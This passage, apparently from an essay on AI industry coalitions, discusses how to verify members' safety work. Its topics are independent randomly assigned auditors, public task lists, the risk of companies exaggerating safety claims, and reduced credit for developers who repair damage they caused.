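Members should not certify their own work. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where lower grades were better, students gave themselves an average grade of 2.4 at the end, while their partners gave them 3.6. Competitors also have reasons to judge the work too harshly or too leniently.

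Hiring an auditor doesn't fully solve the problem if the company chooses and pays the auditor, because a strict auditor may lose the company's business. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

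An AI coalition could copy this by paying certifiers from its common fund and assigning them to members at random. Rechecking their findings would be harder, since an AI company might have to give a second team access to confidential systems. The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, so honest reports may achieve less in a voluntary coalition.

A coalition can publish a list of unfinished tasks, name the member responsible for each, and update the list every month to keep credit from fading before the work ends. Each update gives customers and journalists a reason to look again and, unlike a ceremony for completed work, shows which members are late.

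### Would this turn safety work into advertising?

One objection to public credit is that companies might choose whatever safety work looks best in a press release and exaggerate what they did. Wang and colleagues could not accept some companies' claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that these covered its AI systems. Meta cited material it had already made public as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information.

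Defenders of public credit can reply that a member's motive matters less than the verified result. A hospital that gets its records back is no worse off because the developer wanted good publicity. If the coalition praised only members with no commercial motive, the others would lose a private benefit that can make the work worthwhile for them.

This reply is convincing for repairs that outsiders can test, but less so for work that nobody can check. A developer that searches its records only to impress customers has little reason to search carefully if those customers will never know whether it did. For such work, a coalition should rely on a separate team or on money held in advance.

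A company can also advertise a verified repair without mentioning that its own model caused the damage. To prevent this, each certificate could name the cause of the damage, the member responsible and any unfinished work.

The developer that caused the damage should also get less credit for repairing it than a member that helped voluntarily. Suppose credit is worth $0.6 million per unit of repair, and a careless developer has to do 10 units after its own failure. It would earn $6 million in credit, while a careful developer with nothing to repair would earn none. The coalition could instead record that the careless developer had met its obligation, and motivate it to finish by returning its deposit when the work is done.
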